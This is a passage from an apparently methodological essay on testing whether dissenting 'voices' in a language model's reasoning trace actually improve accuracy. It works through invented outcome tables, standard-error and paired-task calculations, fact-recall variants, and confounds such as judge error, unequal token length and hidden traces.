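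Counting how often the voices repeat shared facts would also help. Córdova and colleagues counted every mention of a shared fact after the first in a discussion, and the same rule would work for a trace. A high count could mean that repetition is drawing attention away from the decisive facts.

### Two invented outcomes

| | A. Monologue | B. Voices | C. Edited voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mostly performed dissent* | | | |
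| Correct answers | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Traces that mention every decisive fact | 77% | 80% | 78% |
| *Dissent that works* | | | |
| Correct answers | 55% | 70% | 56% |
| Traces that mention every decisive fact | 55% | 80% | 57% |

In both outcomes, the simulated voices reach 70% accuracy, and their traces might read equally well. In the upper half of the table, a monologue is almost as accurate, and so are the same traces without their objections, so the dissent is mostly performed. In the lower half, removing the objections lowers accuracy by 14 points, to about the level of the monologue.

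The mention rates suggest how the working dissent helps. Suppose the model is right 82% of the time when its trace contains every decisive fact and 22% of the time otherwise. If a share x of traces contain them all, accuracy is

0.82x + 0.22(1 − x) = 0.22 + 0.60x.

This gives 55% for x = 0.55 and 70% for x = 0.80, so surfacing more facts would account for the whole improvement. If instead the monologue mentioned every fact in 80% of its traces but still scored 55%, the voices would be helping the model weigh or combine facts rather than surface them.

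Chance could also produce gaps between conditions. If each condition used its own 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between accuracies p_B and p_A would be

√[p_B(1 − p_B)/200 + p_A(1 − p_A)/200].

For 70% and 68%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.00105 + 0.00109), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 2-point gap is 2/4.6, or about 0.4 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. For 70% and 55%, the standard error is about 4.8 points, and the 15-point gap is about 3.1 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance.

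A 2-point difference doesn't rule out a much larger effect from dissent. Its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +11 points, so an experiment of this size could lead to a verdict of "mostly performed" even if dissent really adds 10 points.

### Using the same tasks in every condition

Giving every condition the same 200 tasks usually narrows that interval, because hard tasks then lower all the scores together. What matters is how many tasks one condition gets right and the other gets wrong. If the voices alone solve b tasks and the monologue alone solves c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/200, with a standard error of

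√[b + c − (b − c)²/200] / 200.

In the first outcome, the voices solve 140 tasks and the monologue solves 136. Suppose both solve the same 128, which leaves b = 12 and c = 8. The standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to +6. Dissent could still add a few points, but the interval no longer includes 10. In the second outcome, the totals are 140 and 110. If both solve the same 105, then b = 35 and c = 5, the standard error is 3.0 points, and the gap rises from 3.1 to 5.0 standard errors.

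Pairing reduces the standard error only if the conditions tend to succeed on the same tasks. If success in one condition were unrelated to success in the other, the standard error in the first outcome would stay at 4.6 points. Even with the overlap assumed here, a 2-point gap would need about 1,000 tasks to reach two standard errors.

Each edited trace shares its opening with an original, so if an experimenter generates 20 continuations per task, they should not be treated as 20 independent tasks. The experimenter should average the scores within each task before making any comparison. *PACE* handles uncertainty similarly, by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and keeping each task's results from every condition together.

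The counts b and c also help to distinguish performed dissent from dissent that does as much harm as good. Suppose the voices solve 12 tasks that the edited voices miss, and the edited voices solve 10 that the voices miss. The gap is 1 point, as it would be with counts of 42 and 40. The larger counts could mean that the objections changed many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better, or that the model's answers vary a lot from run to run. Rerunning the original traces from the same points, with their objections in place, would show how many answers change by chance alone.

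### When the decisive fact is in the weights

A second version of the experiment leaves the decisive fact out of the prompt and tests whether dissent helps the model recall it. For example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The missing fact is that the car has to be there, which rules out walking despite the short distance. Models averaged 40% on a category of such puzzles in *BrainBench* (2026), which attributes the errors to a failure to activate knowledge the models have.

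The experimenter first checks that the model knows the fact by asking an open question in a separate session, such as "What does a car wash need in order to do its job?", because a yes-or-no question could reveal the fact. The experiment includes only tasks where the model reliably states the fact. The monologue, voices and edited voices conditions then run as before, and a prompt that states the fact replaces forced disclosure.

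Much of the rest of the design comes from *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in four versions: one that left the constraint unstated, one that stated it, one that had a neutral sentence in its place, and a twin in which the constraint no longer applied. A twin of the car-wash question might say the person only wants to buy a gift voucher there. Across 14 models, accuracy was 69–93% when the constraint was unstated and 86–97% when the prompt stated it.

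The twins are essential because a model that always says "drive" would get every original right without recalling anything relevant. Seven of the 14 models scored 13 to 29 points lower on the twins than on the originals. Instructions to reason step by step, list preconditions or imagine the key resource missing made the models mention the constraint in 84–96% of cases. But accuracy on the originals rose by only 1 to 4 points on average, while the gap between originals and twins widened by more than 40 points. Four models with thinking switched on got at most 22% of the twins right. One judge model scored all the answers, so the exact size of the drop on the twins is uncertain. If this experiment used only originals, a voice that always brings up the car would look like successful recall, so a pair should count as solved only when the model gets both versions right.

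The voices may also have little room to improve on the monologue here, since Calderon and colleagues found that ordinary thinking already recovers many stored facts. The facts a voice recalls also have to be true. In *Thinking to Recall*, selecting traces whose stated facts were all correct raised accuracy on one set of questions by a relative 12%, compared with 8% for selecting traces that stated facts, correct or not.

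### Ways the test could mislead

HiddenBench is public, so a model may have seen its tasks and answers in training. New tasks with invented names would help. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) builds chains of facts about made-up words, but the evacuation task can't rely only on invented terms because it needs some real knowledge, such as what water does to a low bridge. The experimenter can also delete the decisive facts from each prompt. If a model still chooses North Hill, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

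Replacing an objection might lower accuracy because the replacement disrupts the trace. In Li, Krishnan and Padman's experiment, adding a neutral sentence to the prompt lowered accuracy in all 14 models, by 2 to 16 points. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting a reasoning step or replacing it with filler generally disturbed the model's processing of later steps more than paraphrasing it did. Two more edits would expose this problem, one that paraphrases the objection and one that replaces an equally long passage containing no objection. If either lowers accuracy to 56%, the fall in the second outcome is only weak evidence about dissent.

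Neutral text can also help by breaking up a mistaken consensus. In *PACE*, when an agent and its four peers had all chosen the same wrong option, the agent abandoned it 4% of the time after reading the peers' messages and 63% of the time after reading messages about unrelated tasks. If the edited voices did better than the originals, the original objections might have been reinforcing the model's first answer.

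*Judge error.* A judge that misses some mentions and records others that never occurred makes the conditions look more alike. Suppose it detects 90% of the traces that contain every decisive fact and wrongly credits 10% of the others. True rates of 80% and 55% then become measured rates of 74% and 54%, so a 25-point gap shrinks to 20. The error is more serious if the judge credits traces more readily in one condition, for instance because a lively exchange looks more thorough.

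The judge also should not know which answers are right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight model judges on traces that all reached the right answer, some through faulty reasoning. The judges' average accuracy at separating faulty traces from sound ones was 59%, where chance is 50%. Giving them the correct answer raised it only to 60%, partly by making them more willing to accept a trace. Finding a planted fact is easier than finding a flaw in reasoning, but people should still check a sample from every condition.

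*Unequal length.* *PACE* gives a useful rule for these comparisons. A comparison can credit the voices with a gain only if the monologue used at least as many tokens, and can rule out a gain only if the monologue used no more. Matching the length of the replaced passages is not enough. *PACE*'s unrelated messages had the same number of characters as the originals, but those debates used 48% more tokens in total. Adding "Wait" to lengthen a short monologue would introduce what the monologue is supposed to lack. A safer method is to stop both conditions at several fixed token budgets and compare their answers at each. Several budgets are needed because the winner can change with the budget, as it did in Tran and Kiela's tests of debate.

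*Hidden traces.* If a model does not show its full reasoning, an experimenter can compare the final answers but cannot count the facts in the real trace or replace an objection in it. *MedCaseReasoning* could not score OpenAI's o3 on its measure for this reason. The monologue condition may also contain dissent, because the model may argue with itself in its hidden reasoning and then write up the result in one voice. The two conditions could then score equally, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that dissent had made no difference.
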